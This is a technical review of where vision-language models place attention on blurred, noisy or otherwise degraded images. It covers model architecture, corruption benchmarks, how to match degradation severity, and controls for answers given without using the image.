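# Where Multimodal Models Look When an Image Is Degraded: Measuring Attention and Testing Whether It Explains Errors

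## How an image reaches the answer, and what attention measures

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question, and produces text. Blur, sensor noise, poor light, fog and heavy compression tend to make its answers worse. Researchers commonly study the resulting errors through attention, the weights with which the model mixes information from different parts of its input. These weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map. The path an image takes through the model, and what the weights measure along it, determine whether the map shows where the model looked and whether a map that misses the relevant object explains a wrong answer.

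### From photograph to answer

A model might be given a photograph of a bus at a stop and asked, "What number is on the front of the bus?" Most current models process the image and question with three components, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists as a vision encoder, a merger (more generally called a connector) and a large language model.

The vision encoder cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The image measures 896 by 896 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The connector then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid and projects these 256 vectors to the length the language model uses, producing the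 image tokens. Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels, so a bus number 40 pixels wide fits within one token or straddles two.

Other models pass the image to the language model differently. Qwen2.5-VL joins four neighbouring patch vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so one image token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Qwen3-VL also merges patches two by two, but it takes further features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the older LLaVA-1.5 as linking the encoder directly to the language model. Llama 3.2 puts no image tokens in the prompt, and its language model instead receives the image vectors through separate cross-attention layers (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language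 Models*, 2025). A cell in one model's attention map may therefore cover four times the area of a cell in another's.

In the more usual design, image tokens and question tokens form a single sequence. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the task as ordinary next-token prediction, except that training never requires the model to predict an image token. The sequence passes through the language model's layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3), and the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. If "42" has the highest probability, the answer begins with 42.

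### The attention formula

Both the encoder and the language model are transformers, and in both, tokens exchange information through the same operation. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give it in its standard form:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key is like a label it is compared with, and the value is the content passed on when they match. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors for all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. Token $i$'s score for token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ so that long vectors do not produce extreme scores. The softmax turns $i$'s scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to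 1. The output for $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, a weighted average of the values, where $v_j$ is $j$'s value.

A head is one such computation with its own matrices. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, adds their combined output to each token's existing vector, and then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. The model's attention to the bus number is therefore not a single value, because there is a separate weight for each head, in each layer, for each token being updated. In this field, "attending" and "looking" are shorthand for these weights only.

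Because the attention weights sum to 1, the weight on the bus can fall only if the weight on something else rises. When no key fits the query well, the weights must still sum to 1, so weight often goes to tokens with little relevant content, known as attention sinks.

### Two places to read attention

In the vision encoder, patches attend to other patches. The encoders in the models above do not receive the question, so their attention on the bus photograph is the same whether the question is about the number or the weather. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also uses window attention, in which a patch attends only to patches in its own window.

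In the language model, text tokens attend to image tokens, and people usually mean the map of this attention when they ask where a model looked. A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. When the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can attend to the image tokens, but, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) notes, the image tokens cannot attend to the question.

That still leaves the choice of which text token to take the attention map from, which matters because image information can reach the answer by two routes. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguish a direct route, from the image tokens to the last token before the answer, from one that passes through the question's tokens first. To tell the routes apart, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of clean images with the same question but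 different answers, and replaced the text tokens' internal states in one run with those from the other. On natural images, 91% of answers about spatial relations changed to match the run that supplied the states, compared with 3% of answers about object identity. A map from the last token would therefore show the route normally used to recognize objects, but miss most of how image information reaches the answer to a spatial question.

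Even for recognition, the model did not need the direct route. When Salazar and colleagues completely blocked the last token from attending to the image, accuracy moved by less than 4 percentage points on every task, because the model could use the question's tokens instead. *What's in the Image?* reports similar evidence. A model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 (1 is perfect) when its generated tokens could not attend to the image, but failed completely when its question tokens could not.

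### What an image token stands for

An attention map assigns each weight to a place in the image, which assumes that a token located over a bus, for example, represents the bus. This is true when the patch enters the encoder but becomes less true with every layer, since each layer adds content from other patches. *ConvCue* (2026) notes that a token corresponds to a location and may also encode context picked up in the encoder.

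Tartaglini and colleagues measured this spread on clean, synthetic scatter plots. They took the encoder vectors at the positions of the data points in one plot and inserted them while the model processed another. At the very start of the encoder, the answer always switched to fit the inserted points, because the tokens had not yet mixed and the swap was equivalent to editing the picture. In deeper layers, the same swap worked less and less often, because some of the information about the points had spread to other tokens. Swapping the whole layer worked better there than swapping only the points or only the background.

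The drift is extreme for a small group of tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the output tokens of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, had abnormally large vectors and mostly lay on uniform background, such as empty sky. These outliers held less information about their own position than normal tokens did, and more about the whole image. A simple classifier could recover a token's position 42% of the time for normal tokens but only 23% of the time for outliers. When classifying the type of aircraft in a picture from a single token, it was right 17% of the time with a normal token and 79% of the time with an outlier.

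*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), however, reports that patch vectors stay surprisingly local even deep in the network, and that mixing happens mainly in the last layer, after which all tokens hold roughly the same information. How reliable the grid is therefore depends on the encoder and on the layers that the connector draws from. A bright cell over the bus is decent evidence that the model used that part of the image, but a bright cell over the sky is only weak evidence.

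### How much, and of what

The output in this formula is a sum of weights times values, but an attention map shows only the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of this omission in BERT, an early text model. They rewrote each head's output as $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after the value and output transformations, and measured the length of each term. The markers that separate passages drew very large weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. Weight and vector length were negatively correlated for these markers (−0.69), so they largely offset each other.

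This gap matters for degraded images. Suppose blur smears the digits on the bus but leaves the shape of the bus and its bright front panel visible. The key may still match the query, so the weight stays where it was, but the value no longer holds a readable number. The attention maps for the clean and blurred images would look alike, even though the model's answer for the blurred image would be wrong.

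### Attention, saliency and two kinds of damage

A saliency map scores image regions by their importance to an output. The scores can come from attention weights, from gradients, or from covering a region and checking how the answer changes. Attention is arguably a weak choice. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued for text models that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered to a prediction should use methods made for that purpose. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) repeats the main reason, which is that weights can shift between tokens without much change in the output. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) multiplies each weight by the positive part of its gradient, which keeps a connection only if it is both heavily used and useful for the answer.

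However, a token's influence on the output does not establish which part of the image the information came from. *Where To Look?* (2026) found that in blurred images, some image tokens had a strong causal effect on a Qwen2.5 model's output but did not consistently lie on the object the question was about. This would be expected if information had already moved between tokens.

From here on, this report considers only natural degradation, real or simulated. Natural degradation, such as blur or fog, arises without regard to the model. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a model fail, and it is often too small for a person to see. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) lists noisy sensors and adversarial attacks as separate sources of conflict between image and text. An attacker can search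 for the pixel changes that pull attention off the bus, so a shift in attention under attack is weak evidence of whether rain on the lens does the same.

### Four explanations of an error

Suppose the model reads a number as 42 in the clean photograph and as 47 in a blurred copy. This change has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Misplaced attention is the most intuitive explanation. When the bus is blurred, attention would shift to a shop sign, and the model would read that instead. If this is right, the share of attention on the evidence region (the part of the image that holds the answer) should drop from the clean to the degraded image, and drop further for wrong answers than for right ones at the same severity. Steering attention back to that region should also correct the answer, provided the digits are still legible.

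A shift towards the text would mean that the model draws less on the image as a whole and more on the wording of the question and on what it learned in training. Here the total share of attention on image tokens should fall, and the wrong answers should resemble what the model says with no image at all. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to this. Barua and colleagues gave four models an image and a passage that supported different answers, and found that blurring the image moved the models towards the passage. For Qwen3.5-4B on scanned documents, mild blur was enough to change the preferred answer. They then modelled the preference as

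$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strength of the evidence from text and image, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights on each, and $\pi_0$ is the preference before any evidence. Blur enters through $e_V$, and the weights stay fixed. With them fixed, the equation still accounted for 69% to 86% of the variance in preferences, depending on the model, on examples and combinations of damage that the fit had not included. So a model can slide towards the text without any change in how it weights the image, simply because the image now has less to offer. An account in terms of reweighting has to show more than the slide.

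When content is lost or misread, attention stays in the right place. The model attends to the front of the bus, but the digits are gone, or they survive in the encoder and the language model misreads them. The attention map should then change little between the right and the wrong answer. A probe (a simple classifier trained on internal vectors) can separate loss from misreading, since it should fail on the encoder if the digits are gone and succeed if the error comes later. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested for loss behaviourally by applying increasingly strong blur, noise, JPEG compression and down-sampling until a model stopped recognising something it had recognised before. The evidence for misreading comes from undamaged images. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deep layers favour the evidence region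 even when the answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details in pictures of flags, car logos and three-legged animals but still often gave the wrong count.

The last account is that the model never used the image for that question and answered from a language prior, meaning the reply that the wording alone suggests. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports this behaviour across eleven models. The answer should then be the same on a clean, a degraded and a blank image, whatever the attention map does, so in its pure form this account cannot explain why 42 became 47. It can explain errors that also occur on the clean image, and correct answers that survive any amount of damage. Both kinds of case will distort a comparison that includes them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) suggests that such cases are common.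 Disturbing the region that a question concerns left the output unchanged on 40% to 97% of samples, even where a probe showed that the encoder had captured the change. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also found that many predictions stayed the same through a sequence of increasing blur. Some of this may be robustness, since a blurred bus is still recognisably a bus, and an unchanged answer does not by itself show that the model ignored the image.

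More than one of the four accounts can be true at once, and one can produce another. Keys come from the same damaged patches as values, so blur that wipes out the digits may also weaken the match that drew attention to those patches. The map would then show less attention on the bus, as the misplaced-attention account predicts, but moving attention back would not recover the digits.

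## Choosing the degradation and recording which answers fail

Testing the four accounts requires many questions that a model answers correctly on a clean image and incorrectly on a degraded one. The number of these cases depends on the type and strength of the degradation, the questions asked and the model. Benchmarks' severity labels predict this number poorly.

### Common corruptions

Most researchers take their degradations from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test image classifiers. It simulates four families of damage (noise, blur, weather and digital), with each type at five severities from mild to extreme. Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues give the number of types as 15 in *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, while Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) use 19 in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models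 to Common Corruptions*.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every colour value of every pixel. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$x'_p = \text{clip}(x_p + \sigma\,\varepsilon_p,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon_p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $x_p$ is the clean value, $\varepsilon_p$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ sets the strength, and the clip cuts off anything outside the range. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, set $\sigma$ to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 for low, mid and high severity. Averaging removes most of this noise, because the mean of $n$ pixels has a noise level of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Over a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, 0.10 shrinks to about 0.007. The overall colour of the patch survives, while a faint line two pixels wide can disappear in the grain.

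Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'(u,v)=\sum_{i,j} G_\sigma(i,j)\,x(u-i,\,v-j), \qquad G_\sigma(i,j)\propto \exp\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weights $G_\sigma$ sum to 1, and $\sigma$ is now a distance in pixels. After blurring, a striped pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels keeps a fraction $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$ of its contrast. If the strokes and gaps of the digits on the bus repeat every 8 pixels, they keep about 15% of their contrast at $\sigma = 2.5$. A pattern 200 pixels across, such as the outline of the front panel, keeps more than 99%. Blur of this strength can therefore make the number unreadable while leaving the bus easy to find.

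Other types of degradation remove different information. In the table below, the descriptions in the middle column follow Usama and colleagues, and the right-hand column lists expectations that still need testing.

| Degradation | What it removes | What attention might do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fine texture and faint edges, everywhere | Spread out, as plain background gains texture |
| Defocus, motion or Gaussian blur | Fine detail | Stay on large objects but lose small ones, or stay put and collect nothing useful |
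| Fog, low contrast | Differences between light and dark | Fade for distant or pale objects |
| Snow, frost | Whole regions, where flakes or crystals cover them | Move to whatever remains visible |
| Pixelation, JPEG compression | Fine detail, with new false edges at block borders | Change little, or catch on the false edges |
| Glass blur, elastic warping | Local shape and the exact position of parts | Follow the displaced parts |

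Warping makes attention maps harder to compare because it can move the evidence region. If a distortion shifts the bus number, an investigator who reuses the box from the clean image will record a loss of attention that never happened. Rotations, flips and crops cause the same problem on a larger scale. Noise, ordinary blur, fog and compression leave everything in place, so they are better suited to comparing maps.

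### Before or after resizing

Most models resize a photograph before cutting it into patches, which changes the strength of a degradation applied beforehand. A model with an input of 896 pixels, such as Gemma 3, shrinks a photograph 3,584 pixels wide fourfold. Blur with $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels on the original then becomes blur of about 0.6 pixels, while the same blur applied after resizing stays at 2.5 pixels, enough to wipe out the digits. If the resizing averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, it also reduces noise of 0.10 to 0.025, close to the low setting in *VLM-RobustBench*. Enlarging a small photograph has the opposite effect on blur, making it wider.

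Degrading the image before or after resizing is defensible. Degrading the original is more realistic, because a dirty lens or a noisy sensor acts before any resizing. Degrading at the model's input size applies the same strength to every image. A study should keep one order throughout and state the strength in pixels of the image that the model receives.

The clean images also have to go through every processing step except the degradation itself. Mireku and colleagues generated their corrupted images at 224 by 224 pixels and saved them as JPEGs, which adds some compression to the noise and blur. A model with an 896-pixel input then enlarges these images fourfold on each side. Unless the clean images go through the same steps, the measured drop includes the effect of lost resolution. Resolution matters enough on its own that Li, Wang and colleagues built *Res-Bench*, a benchmark of 14,400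 samples, to test whether performance holds as it varies. They note that models increasingly accept images of different sizes. In such a model, a degradation that changes the image's size can also change the number of image tokens, and then the clean and degraded attention maps no longer share a grid.

### What fails, and by how much

The broadest record of failures comes from *VLM-RobustBench*. Saxena and colleagues took 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level knowledge with ten options per question. They distorted the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths and seven as on/off changes such as flips, which gave 133 settings. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters answered each question with a single letter. Each image had a fixed random seed, so every model received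 the same noise.

The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the model families.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL: low / mid / high | InternVL3.5: low / mid / high |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (1.5, 3 or 6 times) | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
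| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

JPEG compression at quality 20 leaves visible blocks but lowered scores by less than a point. Upsampling by a factor of 1.5 lowered them several times as much, and the mildest glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average across all nine models. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded distortions caused at their highest strength. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how degraded an image looks is a weak predictor of how much scores fall, and that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect that resampling and local shuffling disturb the patch patterns the encoder learned, but did not test this inside the models.

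The conclusion holds better for compression than for noise. Mild glass blur hurt the Qwen models more than the strongest shot noise did, but the reverse was true for the InternVL models. Part of the accuracy lost on flipped images may not be model error, because the benchmark kept its questions and answer key fixed, and mirroring an image can change the right answer to a question about left and right.

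Within a single type of distortion, severity predicts lost accuracy better. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.71 on MMBench, though only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues also found at least one reversal, where a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one, in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They treat the reversals as true model behaviour because the seeds and settings were fixed, but the results still depend on which questions happened to be in the sample. At low severity on MMMU-Pro, about 2.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.4 points. With 532 questions, the standard error of that loss (the typical error from having only this sample of questions) is about 0.9 points, so many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro could be noise. The glass blur reversal is more convincing because it appeared in both families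 above, with larger differences. The benchmark lists smoothing as the only setting that changes between glass blur's severity levels, so stronger smoothing may be hiding the jagged edges that the shuffling creates.

Longer reasoning did not protect the models from image degradation. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0%, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Averaged over all 133 settings, the Thinking version lost 3.8 points and the direct one about half a point. Presumably the Thinking version used the images more, so it had more accuracy to lose.

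There is less evidence for models released in 2026. The ICML conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* raises the count to 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Its main results are unchanged, with an average loss of about 8 points under mild glass blur and losses of up to 34 points under resampling and warping. Because these figures are an average and a maximum over models, we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.4-mini is more robust than the open-weight models. Results for Molmo2, an open-weight family with a 2026 technical report, are mixed. Its 8-billion-parameter model had the smallest average share of answers change from right to wrong on MMBench (3.2%), but also the largest single loss of the nine models that answer directly, 33.9 points under the strongest upsampling.

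Which corruptions do the most harm also depends on the kind of question. Usama and colleagues built TextVQA-C from 5,000 questions about text in photographs and GQA-C from 12,578 questions about objects and their relations. They ran one older model, LLaVA-1.5, on both sets under 19 corruptions at five severities, for 190 evaluations in total. Clean accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. They report that blur and snow do the most harm to reading, while object reasoning is most affected by frost and impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels).

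The figures from Usama and colleagues support the claim about reading better than the claim about objects. At severity 5, accuracy on text fell to about 45% under zoom blur and about 50% under defocus blur. On the object questions, accuracy was about 50% under impulse noise and 53% under frost, but it was lower under elastic warping (49%) and pixelation (45%). Frost was the most harmful only among the weather types. The results for glass blur on text are also contradictory. One passage gives 56% at severity 5, the best result of any blur, while another lists glass blur as one of the two most damaging corruptions. Usama and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the vision encoder's bias toward coarse structure. That is plausible, but they measured only answers, and pixelation was among the most harmful types in both sets even though it keeps coarse structure.

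Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, divide the questions more finely. They present their benchmark, MLLM-IC, as the first to test fine-grained capabilities under image corruption, such as interpreting global information in an image. Their *Appendix* (2025) describes a reduced version with 50 questions per capability, 8.4% of the full set, which cuts LLaVA's running time on eight graphics cards from 60.7 hours to 5.1. Fifty questions are enough to detect a collapse in one capability, but too few to reliably distinguish a loss of 10 points from a loss of 20.

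### Matching conditions by accuracy lost

"High" shot noise lowers InternVL3.5's accuracy by 12 points, while "high" JPEG compression lowers it by less than one. If attention moves further under the noise, the larger shift may reflect only that the noise did real damage. If both conditions lowered accuracy by the same amount, a remaining difference between the attention maps would be better evidence about the type of damage. Conditions have to be matched in this way separately for each model, since the same shot noise lowers Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only 5 points. Severity labels may not even follow a single scale. In the version that Usama and colleagues used, the "saturate" corruption reduces colour saturation at severities 1 and 2 and increases it from 3 to 5.

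A workable rule has two steps:

- On a pilot set, raise the strength of each degradation gradually and choose the lowest severity that costs at least 15 percentage points.
- On a second set of questions, measure the drop again, and keep the condition if the drop plus 1.645 standard errors reaches 0.15.

The 15-point threshold is a compromise. A much smaller drop yields too few new errors to study, and a much larger one may mean that the image no longer contains anything useful to attend to. The second set is necessary because the pilot picks the first severity that reaches the threshold, and some severities reach it by chance. The multiplier 1.645 comes from a one-sided 95% confidence limit, so if the true drop is 15 points, the rule will wrongly discard the condition only about 5% of the time.

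Since the same questions appear clean and degraded, the standard error should use the pairing. Let $b$ be the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $n$ the number of questions. Then

$$d = b - c, \qquad \text{SE}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-d^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the drop in accuracy. The following numbers are invented. On a pilot set, a model scores 82% on clean images and 79%, 73%, 66% and 51% under Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels. The drops are 3, 9, 16 and 31 points, so the investigator chooses $\sigma = 6$. On 400 new questions, 68 answers go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right:

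$$d = 0.17-0.04 = 0.13, \qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.21-0.0169}{400}}\approx 0.022$$

$$0.13 + 1.645\times 0.022 \approx 0.166$$

This exceeds 0.15, so the investigator keeps the blur. Under a noise condition that also passed the pilot, 52 right answers become wrong and 16 wrong answers become right. The drop is 0.09, the standard error is 0.020 and the total is 0.123. Because the total is below 0.15, the investigator discards this setting and tries stronger noise.

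The rule is lenient, especially in small samples. With 50 questions and the same proportions, the noise condition would have a standard error of 0.057. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop of only 9 points would give a total of 0.184, so the condition would pass. Mireku and colleagues, who used 10 to 50 questions per dataset, warn that differences of 0.1 are within the noise at that size. In one of their breakdowns, a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 50% as defocus blur goes from severity 1 to severity 5. The study lists 50 questions for this model, but every accuracy in the breakdown is a multiple of 10%, as it would be with ten questions. An investigator who wants firm evidence of a 15-point loss can subtract the 1.645 standard errors instead of adding them, but will discard more conditions.

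Preset severity levels often won't provide a match. Upsampling lowered the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy by 13 points at the middle setting and 29 at the high one, so the first preset to reach a 15-point drop overshoots it by 14 points. A factor between 3 and 6 would come closer. Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur are too weak even at the benchmark's strongest setting. At high severity on MMBench, neither is among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine models, and the fifth most harmful never lowers accuracy by more than 12.7 points. A 15-point drop from noise or blur would therefore need a stronger setting than the benchmark includes. On MMMU-Pro, no setting lowered accuracy by more than 14.5 points for any model that answered directly. Removing the image entirely lowered these models' accuracy by only 12 points on average, so degrading the image has little room to reduce accuracy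 on a question set like this.

Two degradations can also lower accuracy equally by causing errors on different questions. If blur causes errors on reading questions and frost causes errors on object questions, their attention maps will differ because the evidence regions differ in size and position. Matching the accuracy loss within each question type removes most of this problem, provided each type has enough questions.

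### The record to keep

Accuracy alone cannot identify the cases to study, because the net drop combines answers that became wrong with answers that became right. Under the mildest glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 8 points on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues report that 10.6% of its answers went from right to wrong, which implies that about 2.4% went from wrong to right. Out of 869 questions, roughly 92 answers became wrong and 21 became right. For some models on MMMU-Pro, more answers become right than become wrong, so accuracy rises slightly on the degraded images.

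The basic record is therefore one row per question, with the clean and degraded answers side by side. *R-Bench* (2024) already paired a reference image with a distorted copy in this way. An invented example, using the bus photograph and a few others under the same blur, might look like this:

| Question | Correct | Clean answer | Blurred answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What number is on the bus? | 42 | 42 | 47 | Broken |
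| What colour is the bus? | Red | Red | Red | Kept |
| What does the shop sign say? | Bakery | Bank | Bakery | Repaired |
| How many people are waiting? | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wrong both times, changed |

An account of degradation has to explain the broken answers. The kept answers from the same condition are their natural comparison, although some will have survived heavy blur only because the model never needed the image. The last row would not affect accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) tests more than 100 models for self-consistency, which can register such a change without an answer key. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, also argue that accuracy misses part of the damage, and that questions which barely separate models dominate current datasets and mask real differences in robustness. Saving the probability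 of every answer option, not only the chosen one, preserves cases in which the model nearly switched answers.

A broken answer should also be a real error, not a scoring failure. Mireku and colleagues found that exact-match scoring rejected "There are two bike handles" when the answer key was "2", and they fixed this by asking for a single word or short phrase. If blur makes a model wordier or more hesitant, the same problem will make correct answers look broken, so the record should include the raw output as well as the score. It should also include the random seed, the degradation strength and the image size at the model's input, because the attention maps have to come from exactly the images that produced these answers.

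## Finding the answers that depend on the image

A model can say that a London bus is red even when the picture is blank. Given a blurred photograph, it will answer correctly whether its attention is on the bus, the kerb or the sky. Therefore, answers that stay the same no matter how blurred the image is don't show where the model looked, and a record of clean and degraded answers usually contains many of them.

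Including questions that a model can answer without the image can make degradation seem less harmful than it is. In an invented example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with clean images, and 55 of those 90 correctly with a blank image. With blurred images, it answers 70 of the 90 correctly, including all 55. Blur therefore causes errors on 22% of the 90 questions, but on 57% of the 35 that the model needed the image to answer.

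| | Right when clean | Still right under blur | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also right with a blank image | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong with a blank image | 35 | 15 | 20 (57%) |
| All | 90 | 70 | 20 (22%) |

The model seems fairly robust overall, but it lost more than half of the answers that needed the image. Questions it can answer without the image also distort the comparison of attention maps. They account for 55 (79%) of the 70 kept answers, so comparing all 70 with the 20 broken answers would mostly compare guessing with reading the image. The informative comparison is between the 20 broken answers and the 15 kept answers that needed the image.

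### Taking the image away

An investigator can ask the questions without the pictures by sending only the text, which leaves out the image tokens, or by replacing each picture with a blank image of the same size. The blank image is the closer control for work on attention because it keeps the image tokens, so the attention map has the same grid.

Models keep much of their accuracy without images. Zhou and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks. Removing the images lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 34.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 68.1% to 37.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 54.7% to 34.2% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four proprietary models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Without images, these models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure is not corrected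 for guessing, though. On four-option questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of that score by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues found that a model was markedly less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. In the second case, models often described a picture that did not exist and reasoned from it. A control should therefore leave the question unchanged, since an instruction to guess would understate how well the model can answer without the image.

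A blind test without training can also miss patterns in the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both built from question templates. Such a test is useful for choosing a dataset, but the model under study is a better guide for sorting individual answers, because it may not use the patterns that another model can learn.

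*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's responses with and without the image, but treats the result only as a behavioural proxy. A matching answer shows that the model didn't need the image to give that answer, but it may still have used the image when it had one.

### Blurring in steps

A blank image is an all-or-nothing test. Zhou and colleagues instead blurred each image in seven steps, with kernels (the squares of pixels that the blur averages over) growing from 3 by 3 to 61 by 61. At the last step, object outlines were indistinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the clean answer at every step:

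$$C_i = E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge \dots \wedge E_i$$

Here $E_j$ is true if the answer at level $j$ equals the clean answer, level 1 is the clean image, and $\wedge$ means "and". An answer that changes and later returns to the clean answer does not count. This matters because a coin flip matches the clean answer to a yes/no question half the time at a single blur level, but only once in 128 times at all seven levels.

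By this stricter count, an average of 32.2% of answers across the benchmarks never changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 28.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48.1% for LLaVA. LLaVA also lost the least accuracy, 12.4 points compared with 22.8 and 28.4 for the two Qwen models. A small loss in accuracy can thus mean that a model used the image less to begin with.

The most striking result came from RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE test, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues interpret this to mean that the benchmark gives credit for answers that do not change when the image loses detail.

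Blur cannot make an unchanged answer wrong, because the model gave the same answer on the clean image. The 93.3% accuracy of the unchanged answers therefore shows only that they were about as accurate as the other answers on clean images. The share of answers that were unchanged is more informative, although some may be unchanged because the model is robust to blur.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took a coarser approach with seven open-weight models. They blacked out part of each image or mixed it with random noise, a condition they call "blur" although it involves no blur filter. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the models on POPE and on A-OKVQA, whose questions also require outside knowledge.

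| Model and test | Clean | Half black | Three-quarters black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, POPE | 96 | 87 | 81 | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, A-OKVQA | 90 | 79 | 72 | 73 | 51 |
| Gemma-3-12B, POPE | 94 | 89 | 80 | 54 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B, A-OKVQA | 84 | 74 | 68 | 66 | 46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 94 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, A-OKVQA | 77 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 38 |

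Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls less than such severe damage would suggest. The losses are larger as a share of what the image adds to the score. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 46 points higher with the clean image than with no image. It keeps 31 of those points when three-quarters of the image is black, but only 10 under heavy noise. The conclusion holds better on A-OKVQA, where the model keeps 22 of 39 points under the same noise.

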